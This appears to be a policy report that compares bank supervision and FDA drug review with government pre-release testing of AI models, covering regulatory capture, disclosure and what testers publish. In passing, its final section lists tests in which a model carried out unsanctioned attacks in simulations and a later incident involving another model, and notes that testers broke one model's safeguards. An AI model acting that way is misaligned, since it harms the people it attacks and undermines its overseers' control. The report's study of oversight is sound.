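The strongest explanation for the leniency was local unemployment. State supervisors seem to have gone easier on banks out of concern for the local economy. They were also more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the promise of jobs at banks. Although the leniency made the ratings less reliable, most of it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the banks did not bring it about.

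The study cannot show the effect of a relationship's length, because both sets of examiners kept returning to the same banks. The examiners differed in whom they worked for and what resources they had. That difference matters for AI testers too, because the British government employs them and has an economic agreement with Anthropic, which gives it some of the same mixed interests as a state banking department.

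Agarwal and colleagues used ratings, while *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) examined corrections to banks' reports. The paper measured regulators' strictness by how they enforced capital requirements. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the study covered commercial banks from 2001 to 2010 and focused on errors that overstated banks' capital. Strict regulators were more likely to make banks correct their reports. The difference was greatest before economic downturns and at banks with riskier assets, where a false report could do the most harm.

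Strict regulators probably saw more corrections because lenient regulators let similar mistakes stand. The banks under strict regulators could instead have made more mistakes to begin with, but this is less likely because banks also reported more bad loans when tougher examiners took over. Both studies suggest that strictness improves disclosure to the supervisor when the company cannot end the relationship.

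### Does more supervision make banks safer?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an office move in 1983. The office supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which are lenders that specialise in home loans, in several southern states. It moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff did not go with it. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, and the two remaining field agents had to supervise almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

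Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these thrifts with thrifts in other districts. With fewer examiners, these thrifts grew faster, made riskier loans, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. Thrifts in the other districts had to follow identical rules, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), so the rules alone had not kept them cautious.

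In 1986 the national supervisor sent 250 staff from around the country to examine thrifts in the region, and the additional risk-taking stopped. Most of these examiners did not know the thrifts they visited, so supervision could change what the thrifts did without years of acquaintance. The number of examiners probably helped, however, and the experiment cannot show whether a familiar team would have done better.

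Supervisory attention also matters at less neglected banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of how supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Fed district get extra attention, even allowing for their size, complexity and risk. Because districts differ, a bank can be among the largest in its district while a similar bank elsewhere ranks much lower. The researchers matched such banks and found that those with more attention had safer loans, steadier results and less trouble in industry downturns, without lower growth or profits.

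Close supervision thus appears to do more good than harm on average, even if some examiners become too friendly. But these studies measured risk, and a bank can become safer without becoming more honest. Kandrac and Schlusche, Hirtle and colleagues, and Lucca were all Fed economists when they did this work. Outside researchers struggle to repeat this work because ratings and records of examiners' time are confidential.

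### The revolving door in banking

Studies of people moving between banks and their supervisors suggest that the practice deserves a better reputation than it has. In "The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of publicly available CVs to trace the careers of federal and state regulators and test two explanations for why banks hire them. If banks hire regulators as a reward for leniency, more should leave for the industry when enforcement is weak, but if banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules, more should leave when enforcement is intense and that knowledge is valuable.

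More regulators left when enforcement was intense, which supports the second explanation. This eases the worry that regulators do favours for banks, but a regulator who expects to sell expertise has a reason to keep the rules complicated. The researchers also found that many more regulators left for the private sector in good times, and that better-educated staff had been staying for shorter periods. Supervisors may therefore lose experienced people during a boom, when banks are building up the risks that later cause failures.

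Sophia Shive and Margaret Forster found in "The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators" (2017) that measures of risk at financial companies tended to fall after the companies hired former regulators. If the companies had wanted influence at the agency so that they could take more risks, risk should have risen. But a company might also hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful.

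Neither study rules out individual abuses. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from an ex-colleague still at the Fed. Goldman paid $50 million in 2015 to settle with New York State's financial regulator, and both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The studies may also miss examiners who are lenient in the hope of a job they never get, since they don't appear in the figures for people who moved.

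Since late 2005, federal law has required a senior examiner who was responsible for a bank to wait a year after leaving the agency before working for that bank. This delays the most obvious temptation, a job at the bank being examined, but does not stop an examiner from impressing other banks.

### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim's team interviewed staff and gave Dudley a confidential report in 2009, which later became public through the official inquiry into the crisis.

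Beim described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Staff looked for consensus before they acted, and warnings weakened as they passed through meetings. One employee told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Interviews cannot show how often this happened or whether it changed any bank's behaviour. But the criticism is more believable than it would be from a rival agency, because employees have little to gain from describing their own workplace as captured.

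Most of what Beim described is closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to a bargain. Banks did not have to ask for deference, because the examiners depended on bank staff for information and wanted them to keep talking. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the prevailing view and encouraging them to speak up.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011, when it was recruiting specialists after the financial crisis. It assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. It dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from the recordings.

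In one case, Goldman planned to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a fee, which would make Santander's capital look stronger. The New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman privately called the deal "legal but shady." His team asked Goldman about it, but the meeting was polite and the deal went ahead. Some examiners worried after the meeting that they had pushed too hard.

The other dispute concerned Goldman's rules on conflicts of interest. Segarra concluded that the company had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. The senior supervisor pressed her to soften that finding, and she refused. Segarra sued over her dismissal, and a federal judge threw the case out in 2014, ruling that whistleblower law did not cover her claim. The New York Fed denied dismissing her for her findings.

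The recordings are unusually good evidence because they capture the discussion behind a finding as well as its final wording. But they are a selection from one team over a few months, and Segarra's colleagues may have believed that Goldman had a policy, if a poor one. The extracts show examiners with full legal powers treating a difficult question as a risk to their relationship with Goldman, though they don't show Goldman offering anything in return for leniency.

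### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 was the second-largest bank failure in American history at the time. SVB had invested heavily in securities that lost value as interest rates rose. Its customers were largely technology companies, and 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, according to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. When the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold, depositors withdrew about $40 billion in a day.

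EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports that the Fed's examiners cited 54 matters requiring attention before Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, but did not order the bank to change the securities holdings that helped to bring it down. The Fed also moved slowly, according to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Examiners at the regional Reserve Bank had the authority to change a rating but typically sought agreement from the Board's staff first. They spent more than seven months developing a memorandum of understanding on the bank's weaknesses, and SVB failed before they issued it.

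SVB told its supervisors enough for them to make a long list of criticisms, and the delay came after that. Depositors could not read those criticisms, so they had no warning from the supervisors.

Investigators agree on this but disagree about the cause. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's own review, published in April 2023. It attributed the failure to extremely poor management, weakened regulation and supervisors who were unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023). The review also cited earlier policy changes as "promoting a less assertive supervisory approach", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*. SVB had faced lighter capital and liquidity requirements under a 2018 law and the rules that followed.

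Five months later, the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) had a different emphasis. It found that the supervisors' approach had not kept up with the bank's changing risks. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted that the inspector general did not list a less assertive culture among the root causes, and argued that this difference should affect which reforms follow.

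Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, then commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling Advisory Group. Its first findings, in September 2026, were that staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022 and that the 2018 law had not caused the delay. Examiners had felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. According to the second set of findings, summarised in EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), staff took substantial action but failed to solve the problem because authority was divided between the Board and the Reserve Banks.

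Barr's explanation suits people who want stricter rules, and Starling's suits Bowman's plan to reorganise supervision. A June 2026 letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), questioned Starling's independence because of its ties to Randal Quarles, the former vice chair whose policies Barr's review had criticised. Starling's findings cleared Quarles. The Fed has not published Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusions.

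None of these findings proves that SVB captured its supervisors. The bank's chief executive did sit on the board of the San Francisco Fed, its supervisor, until the bank failed. Fed rules keep such directors out of supervision, but American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports complaints that the public record does not examine conflicts of interest closely enough. On the published evidence, excessive caution and unclear authority explain the delay at least as well as favours to the bank do.

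### Changes to supervision in 2025 and 2026

Bowman has used SVB's failure as a reason to change how the Fed supervises banks, and argued in *Modernizing financial regulation* that SVB's dozens of unresolved findings show that "more findings do not equal better supervision". In October 2025 the Fed published its operating principles for supervisors for the first time. They direct staff to focus on material financial risks, meaning those that could seriously damage a bank, and to have them addressed early.

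Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. In September 2026 the federal agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, as a new housing law required, so more banks will go longer between examinations. In October Bowman announced five supervisory regions, each under one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

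The regional leaders could reduce delays in supervisory action like those at SVB, because examiners would know who decides. Another change addresses examiners' fear of making a mistake. Examination teams must now send supervision leaders a monthly report of any matter on which they were unsure whether to act, so examiners can no longer assume it is safe to stay quiet about a doubt and do nothing.

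The cuts are harder to defend on the evidence. In the studies described above, thrifts took more risks when their region lost nearly all its examiners, and banks that got more attention from supervisors were safer. Losing 30% of a division is much less drastic, and better priorities might make up for it. Most of the changes are less than a year old, so nobody can tell yet.

### What carries over to AI testing

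Bank examiners and AI testers both return to companies that understand their own products better than any outsider. Both rely on judgement, work mostly in confidence and come from a small pool of specialists whom the industry also wants to hire. The habits that Beim and Segarra described could easily develop in a testing body, and the SVB case shows that access is not enough if nobody acts on the findings. AI testers are in an even weaker position than SVB's examiners were, because they can only advise.

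The most important difference between banks and AI developers is that banks cannot refuse an examination. A federal examiner who downgrades a bank still returns on schedule. Banks reported more bad loans when tougher examiners took over, but a developer that dislikes tough testers can offer them less time, fewer documents or no model at all. Strictness that improved disclosure in banking might therefore reduce it in AI testing. The bank studies cannot show how large this effect would be, because every bank in them had to submit to examination.

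Banks have some freedom to choose between supervisors, and this is the part of banking most like AI. Countrywide switched supervisors when its existing ones became more critical, and Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient that state's supervisors were compared with federal ones. A developer has similar options if it can choose between American testers, British testers and private evaluators, though it can also decline all of them.

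Every bank also reports the same kinds of figures each quarter and receives a rating on the same scale, which is how researchers could tell that state examiners were lenient. AI tests change with each model, and no two testing bodies have alternated on a fixed schedule with the same developer, so a lenient AI tester would be much harder to identify.

The reasons for secrecy also differ between banks and AI developers. Publishing supervisors' concerns about a bank can cause it to fail when it could otherwise have survived. Attackers can exploit a published flaw in an AI model, but mostly only until the developer fixes it. A testing body could therefore publish many findings after a delay, whereas a bank's old ratings might still alarm depositors.

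These differences also affect any plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies. Examiners stationed at a bank can ask awkward questions and expect to keep their access, because the law gives them the right to be there. Evaluators working in a developer's office by invitation would be just as close to its staff, but the developer could ask them to leave.

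## What do long relationships between drug companies and the FDA show?

Drug review resembles pre-release AI testing more closely than bank examination does, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges one product at a time before patients can use it. Large drug companies go through review repeatedly, so they and the FDA expect to deal with each other again. FDA researchers have also compared the agency's confidential letters with what the companies told the public. Secrecy rules make that kind of study very difficult in banking.

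### From the first meeting to the factory inspection

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the FDA its plans and laboratory results, and the agency can stop the trial. They then meet periodically over several years. Some formal meetings are for particular occasions, such as the end of a trial phase or a stalled project, while a "Type C" meeting can cover almost anything. Before they pay for a large trial, companies use these meetings to find out what evidence the FDA will accept.

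After the trials, the company submits its results, including data on individual patients, so that FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis. The agency can turn away an application that is too deficient to review. Otherwise it aims to decide within ten months, or six for priority drugs. For most new drugs, this period starts after a two-month check of the application. The agency may consult a committee of outside experts, and it usually follows their advice.

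The FDA's review ends in an approval or a complete response letter. According to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the agency sends this letter when it will not approve an application in its current form, and the letter describes the deficiencies the agency found. The company can correct them and apply again. After an approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and FDA inspectors have a legal right to enter its factories.

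In October 2025, the FDA refused to approve a version of AstraZeneca's lupus drug Saphnelo that patients inject under the skin. Late in the review, the company had replaced a dataset that contained errors. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s CRLs reveal critical errors in AstraZeneca’s Saphnelo data* (2026), the FDA asked for corrected raw data, a list of every change for every patient with the reason for it, and an explanation of how the errors were found. AI testers could ask a developer the same questions, but the FDA could withhold approval until it was satisfied with the answers.

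The FDA's control over trials also weakens the reason for silence that Dye identified, which is that the audience may doubt whether a result exists. A trial in the United States can't begin until the FDA allows it, so the company can't later pretend that it never ran one. But this doesn't guarantee honest data. Fierce Pharma also reported that in 2021, after applying for approval of a kidney-disease drug, the drug company FibroGen admitted manipulating the drug's safety data. The FDA rejected the drug.

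### The companies pay for much of the review

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency committed to faster decisions. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. In the early 2020s, industry fees covered about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, including fees from generic drug makers.

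A company pays the application fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. Companies are more likely to gain influence when the FDA and the industry renegotiate the fee programme. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal they agree on a "commitment letter" that sets deadlines and procedures, which the FDA then sends to Congress. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would lose much of the money it uses to pay reviewers. As a safeguard, according to the think tank American Action Forum, the FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding of the agency above a set level, which stops the fees from simply replacing taxpayers' money.

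The latest negotiations between the FDA and the drug industry ended in spring 2026. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counted 127 negotiating sessions. The trade association BIO (2026) describes itself as a lead industry negotiator of the agreement. Patient and consumer groups met with the agency separately. At the seventh of these meetings, a half-hour video call on 20 May, the FDA (2026) confirmed that its talks with the industry were over.

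The industry also appears to have won a concession on where companies run trials. The Trump administration wanted more first-in-human trials in the United States. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), a proposed $10 million penalty for running them abroad had become a $2 million fee reduction for running them at home by April. This shows that companies can bargain effectively, but the dispute was about industrial policy, so it is poor evidence that they weakened the FDA's safety standards.

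The public can at least read what the FDA and drug companies negotiate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the FDA asked for comments on the proposed letter on 14 August, held a public meeting in September and accepted written comments until 16 October. The letter would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032, and Congress must pass a new law before the current one expires in September 2027. When CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it published neither a draft nor the final terms.

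### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines that companies negotiated in return for their fees may have affected the quality of the FDA's decisions. In "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that after the 1992 law, decisions bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

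The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. A reviewer short of time might approve a drug with questions still open, which would explain both results.

These estimates are very uncertain because safety withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the odds could have been slightly higher or many times higher. FDA staff disputed the study's data in the same journal, and the researchers stood by their conclusion. The result could also arise if difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more problems later, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, whose reviews were presumably difficult too.

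The FDA can meet the deadline without approving a drug by sending a refusal letter. But that letter can set a company back by months or years, so a reviewer who needs only a few more weeks may think it too harsh. The commitment letter proposed in 2026 would let the FDA extend the deadline once, at its discretion. If Carpenter and his co-authors were right, this small change could prevent some bad approvals.

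### What companies told the public about refusals

The FDA traditionally treated its refusal letters as confidential, so the company decided how much investors and patients would learn. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, examined how much companies disclosed. They took all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued a refusal letter between August 2008 and June 2013, broke each letter into separate statements, and looked for the same statements in the company's press release.

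The FDA had serious grounds for its refusals. Of the 61 letters, 29 cited deficiencies in both safety and efficacy, and only 13% cited neither. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for 13 others the release matched none of the letter's statements. Press releases therefore gave the public none of the FDA's reasons in 24 of the 61 cases (39%). The table shows how often press releases matched particular parts of the letters.

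| Content of the FDA's letters | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The 14% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, because it counts minor faults the same as serious ones and no press release would list every fault in a long letter. Failing to mention deaths is harder to excuse. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug than among those who did not, and six of the companies did not mention this in a press release.

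Companies were much more open about having to run another trial. They probably had little choice, since investors would notice when a drug arrived years late. The model of repeated rounds predicts this pattern, in which companies disclose facts that would come out anyway and keep quiet about those that would stay hidden.

Companies were even less open about applications that the FDA declined to review. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied 103 refusal letters, which contained 644 reasons. Companies publicly disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the reasons (5%). These researchers also worked at the FDA, which had an interest in showing that its decisions were better founded than companies implied. But the gap between the letters and the disclosures is so large that the researchers' choices in matching statements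 probably don't explain most of it.

In both studies, the FDA already had the companies' data and had told them what was wrong with it. A company can therefore disclose very thoroughly to a regulator and still disclose poorly to the public. This matters for AI because AI developers also write many of the public summaries of government tests.

### The FDA starts to publish its letters

An FDA task force proposed publishing refusal letters in 2010. The industry objected that the letters contained confidential business information and that the FDA could not legally release them without each company's permission (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). Scott Gottlieb, who later led the agency, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but did not publish the letters. He blamed the staff time needed to remove trade secrets rather than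 the industry's objections, as quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

The agency changed course under the second Trump administration. On 10 July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. These revealed less than their number suggests because, as Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, all of them concerned products that the agency later approved, and most were already public in the approval files.

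The FDA took a more important step in September 2025, when it released 89 previously unpublished letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It promised to publish new letters promptly, with the company's name but without trade secrets. It argued that other companies could learn from the mistakes and that publication would ensure companies gave investors complete information.

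This gave companies a new reason to be accurate. The law firm Debevoise warned clients in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors could now compare a company's statements with the FDA's words and use any discrepancy in a lawsuit. In February 2026 the biotech company Disc Medicine published its refusal letter when it announced the refusal, which BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* presents as a break with the industry's usual practice. AstraZeneca received its Saphnelo letter on 10 October 2025 but did not disclose it until 3 February 2026, and the public could read about the "critical data quality issues" only when the FDA published the letter.

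Two companies are too few to show that the policy worked. A better test would be to repeat the study by Lurie and colleagues with the letters issued since September 2025 and see whether press releases now match more than 14% of the statements in them.

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA for an unnamed drug company, asking the agency to involve companies more and to remove all confidential information from the letters. The agency then stopped releasing letters, according to Fierce Biotech (2026), and did not confirm the pause until July. Within days of confirming it, the FDA published 14 more letters, or 16 by the count in BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). By then Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left. Before leaving, he had asked Congress to give the agency explicit authority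 to release the information, and the FDA had proposed a rule to the same end. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again.

The lawyer Eva Temkin raised a different objection at a June 2026 conference, arguing that releasing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and may hinder its discussions with companies, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Expert*. The second concern is reasonable for informal talks, in which a company may volunteer a doubt. It is weaker for trial data, which a company has to submit to get approval. Nobody has yet measured whether companies became less candid after September 2025, and the stops and starts will make that difficult.

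### Inspectors who return to the same plant

The bank studies could not isolate the effect of a relationship's length, because their examiners also differed in other ways. A study of FDA inspections comes closer. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) followed medical device factories, which the FDA also oversees, over seven years. Its data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, according to DOTmed's *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA* (2017).

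In one study, bad inspections were generally followed by more recalls, as they should be if inspectors can recognise a poorly run plant. But the more often an inspector had already visited a plant, the less reliably the inspector's findings predicted its recalls. Compared with an inspector's first visit, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspections found.

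Ball suggested in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that inspectors grow complacent. The rising risk could have other explanations. The FDA may send an inspector back to plants it already considers risky, or an inspector who knows a plant well may persuade its managers to recall a product they would otherwise have left on sale. These explanations account less well for the loss of predictive power. If experience mainly taught inspectors where to look, their later findings should have predicted recalls better than their first ones did.

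The researchers recommended rotating inspectors and estimated that this could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. They projected this from past data and did not test a rotation. The estimate also assumes that new inspectors would do as well on a plant's fifth inspection as on its first. Still, the study is probably the best evidence so far that familiarity itself can make an overseer worse, even without favours or promises of jobs.

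A separate concern is that reviewers may be lenient toward drug companies because they hope to work for them later. "Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers" (2016), by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, traced 55 FDA staff who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. A reviewer can therefore reasonably expect such a job, but the study did not examine whether the 15 had been more lenient than their colleagues. The drug industry is also the obvious employer for a specialist who reviews cancer drugs, so the figure is weak evidence of capture.

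### Aducanumab

The best-documented dispute about the FDA's closeness to a drug company concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staffs of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, is based on an 18-month investigation and more than 500,000 pages of documents.

Biogen stopped both of its large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in March 2019, after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, discussed the results at a conference with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office. On further analysis, one trial looked better than the other. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to examine the data together in a working group.

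Over the next year, Biogen and the FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The exact number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a complete record. Biogen took the notes at the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency. At least 66 of the calls and exchanges had no official record.

In September 2019, an FDA statistician concluded that the trials had not provided substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, after the agency's statisticians had raised concerns, their division was no longer invited to the working group, which continued to meet with Biogen.

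In 2020 the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the outside experts who would advise on whether to approve the company's drug. The agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and in those cases its staff had first agreed on a common position. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses, and the FDA asked the company to move a paragraph the agency had written into Biogen's section. The FDA's statisticians received the document two or three days before their comments were due.

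On 6 November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 advisers recommended approving aducanumab. In April 2021 an internal FDA council also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval, and the agency switched to accelerated approval. This lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In this case the measurement was a reduction in amyloid plaque in the brain. The FDA had never asked its advisers about accelerated approval. It approved the drug on 7 June, and three advisers resigned in protest.

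The FDA defended its contact with Biogen, but not every procedure it followed. Its internal review, finished a week before the approval, found "no evidence" that the interactions before Biogen filed its application were inappropriate. Patients had few treatments, the data were complicated, and Dunn had thought that one trial might be "a home run". Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022) quotes the agency's response to the congressional report, which was that its job is to "frequently interact with companies" so that it has adequate information. But the internal review also found that the collaboration had exceeded the norm in some respects, and that the joint document was inappropriate when the agency's own staff disagreed so strongly.

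The general defence has merit, because a regulator that talks to a company early can prevent a badly designed trial, and it should not ignore a promising Alzheimer's drug for the sake of appearances. Lecanemab, a later amyloid-removing drug from Biogen and its partner Eisai, slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. This result makes the FDA's interest in plaque look more reasonable, but it does not fix the weaknesses in the evidence for aducanumab.

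The defence is weaker in this case because the committees' staff found that the FDA had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analyses that might have justified its enthusiasm. As the FDA had more contact with Biogen, it also had less contact with its own sceptics. Biogen knew what the agency planned to tell its advisers before the agency's statisticians did.

Whether this was regulatory capture is less clear. Internal documents show that Biogen wanted a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators", which is some evidence of intent. But the FDA's minutes show that the agency also favoured working jointly, and it recommended approval for all people with Alzheimer's disease even though Biogen had tested the drug only in people at early stages of the disease. Biogen had applied for a broad label, but some of its staff worried that asking for one would hurt the company's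 credibility. A shared belief in the drug explains this at least as well as an exchange of favours.

The FDA's statisticians had seen enough of the data to object, so the main failure was their lack of influence over the agency's position rather than inadequate disclosure to the regulator. The public learned most of this only because journalists and Congress investigated. The drug sold poorly after Medicare restricted coverage.

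### Powers that AI testers lack

Frequent contact is also normal in AI testing. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week while working on biological safeguards in 2025, and the work led to fixes. The aducanumab case suggests asking who took part in such meetings, who kept the notes, and whether the testers had settled their own view before they showed the developer a draft. UK AISI's practice of drafting its report before testing may help with the last question. The study of device inspections gives a separate reason to bring in new testers, even when nobody suspects the old ones of wrongdoing.

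The comparison between the FDA and AI testers fails when the FDA rejects a drug. The company has to return to the FDA if it wants to sell that drug in the United States, so the agency can be strict without losing access to the next application. But AI testers who stop working with a developer lose access to its next model.

The burden of proof also differs. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, so missing data count against it. AI testers must find faults themselves, and missing documents limit what they know without delaying the release. Similarly, an FDA reviewer who runs out of time can refuse the application, but AI testers who run out of time before a launch can only report that they did not finish.

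The FDA's greater power also makes it more valuable to influence. Biogen estimated that aducanumab could bring in up to $18 billion a year, but it could not sell the drug in the United States without the agency's approval. An AI developer that won over its testers would get a more favorable report and perhaps some protection from stricter officials, but it can sell its model either way. Developers therefore have less to gain from capturing a voluntary testing body than drug companies have from capturing the FDA, although they can apply pressure more easily, by withholding their next model.

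## How much of what the testers learn reaches the public?

FDA researchers could measure how much drug companies left out of their press releases by comparing the releases with the agency's refusal letters. Outsiders cannot do the same for AI tests because the testers send their full reports to the developers, and the public sees only what the testers or developers choose to release.

### From the testers to the reader

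A finding from a government test usually ends up in one of four places:

- The testing body publishes its own report on the model, as UK AISI did for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.
- The developer describes the test in its system card. OpenAI disclosed in this way that UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round.
- The testing body pools results from many models without naming them.
- Neither side publishes anything.

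A tester's verdict carries less weight when the company being tested reports it than when the tester does. Anthropic, for example, told the public about CAISI's praise for the safeguards of Fable 5, but NIST's list of CAISI publications includes no report on Fable 5 that readers could check the praise against.

Developers write their own system cards and decide what goes in them. It is less clear who controls the testers' reports. The announcements of the access agreements do not mention any right for a developer to edit or block a report, but the agreements themselves are secret. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, attaches nondisclosure requirements to the government's access to covered models, which could give developers some control over findings from those tests. In the clearest known case of someone blocking reports, Trump administration officials reportedly told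 CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing them.

### What UK AISI has published

The table lists AI Security Institute blog posts from January 2025 to October 2026 whose titles or summaries name the models the institute tested.

| Date | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 | Alignment |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities |
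| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber abilities |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber abilities compared with those of closed models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with CAISI | Cyber abilities |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Its behaviour in the July 2026 incident |

Seven of these ten models come from Anthropic or OpenAI and three from Chinese companies. None comes from Google DeepMind, although it too has an arrangement with the institute. Readers who rely on the blog cannot tell whether the institute tested Google's models and kept the results private or did not test them. No post discusses how useful a particular model would be for building biological weapons, and the omission is probably deliberate.

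By the start of 2026, UK AISI had tested 30 models and named five of them in blog posts about their test results, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

The institute published more of what it had learned in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, which pools two years of evaluations. The report compares two models, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other, but names neither. A post from May 2026 likewise describes a general trend, with the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own doubling every few months.

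Pooling results makes it less risky for a developer to be open with the testers, because a bad result is published only as part of an average. The public still learns about the overall danger, which is mainly what a minister needs to know when deciding on budgets or laws. But pooled results don't help a hospital choose between two AI models, and they deny credit to the safer developer, such as the company whose safeguards took 40 times the effort to break.

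### The American record

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, as the Miami Herald reported, but had published reports on few of them. The table counts reports devoted to particular models, including those written with UK AISI.

| Period | On American models | On Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| January 2025 to 5 May 2026 | 0 | 3 |
| After the June 2026 order to stop | 0 | 3 |

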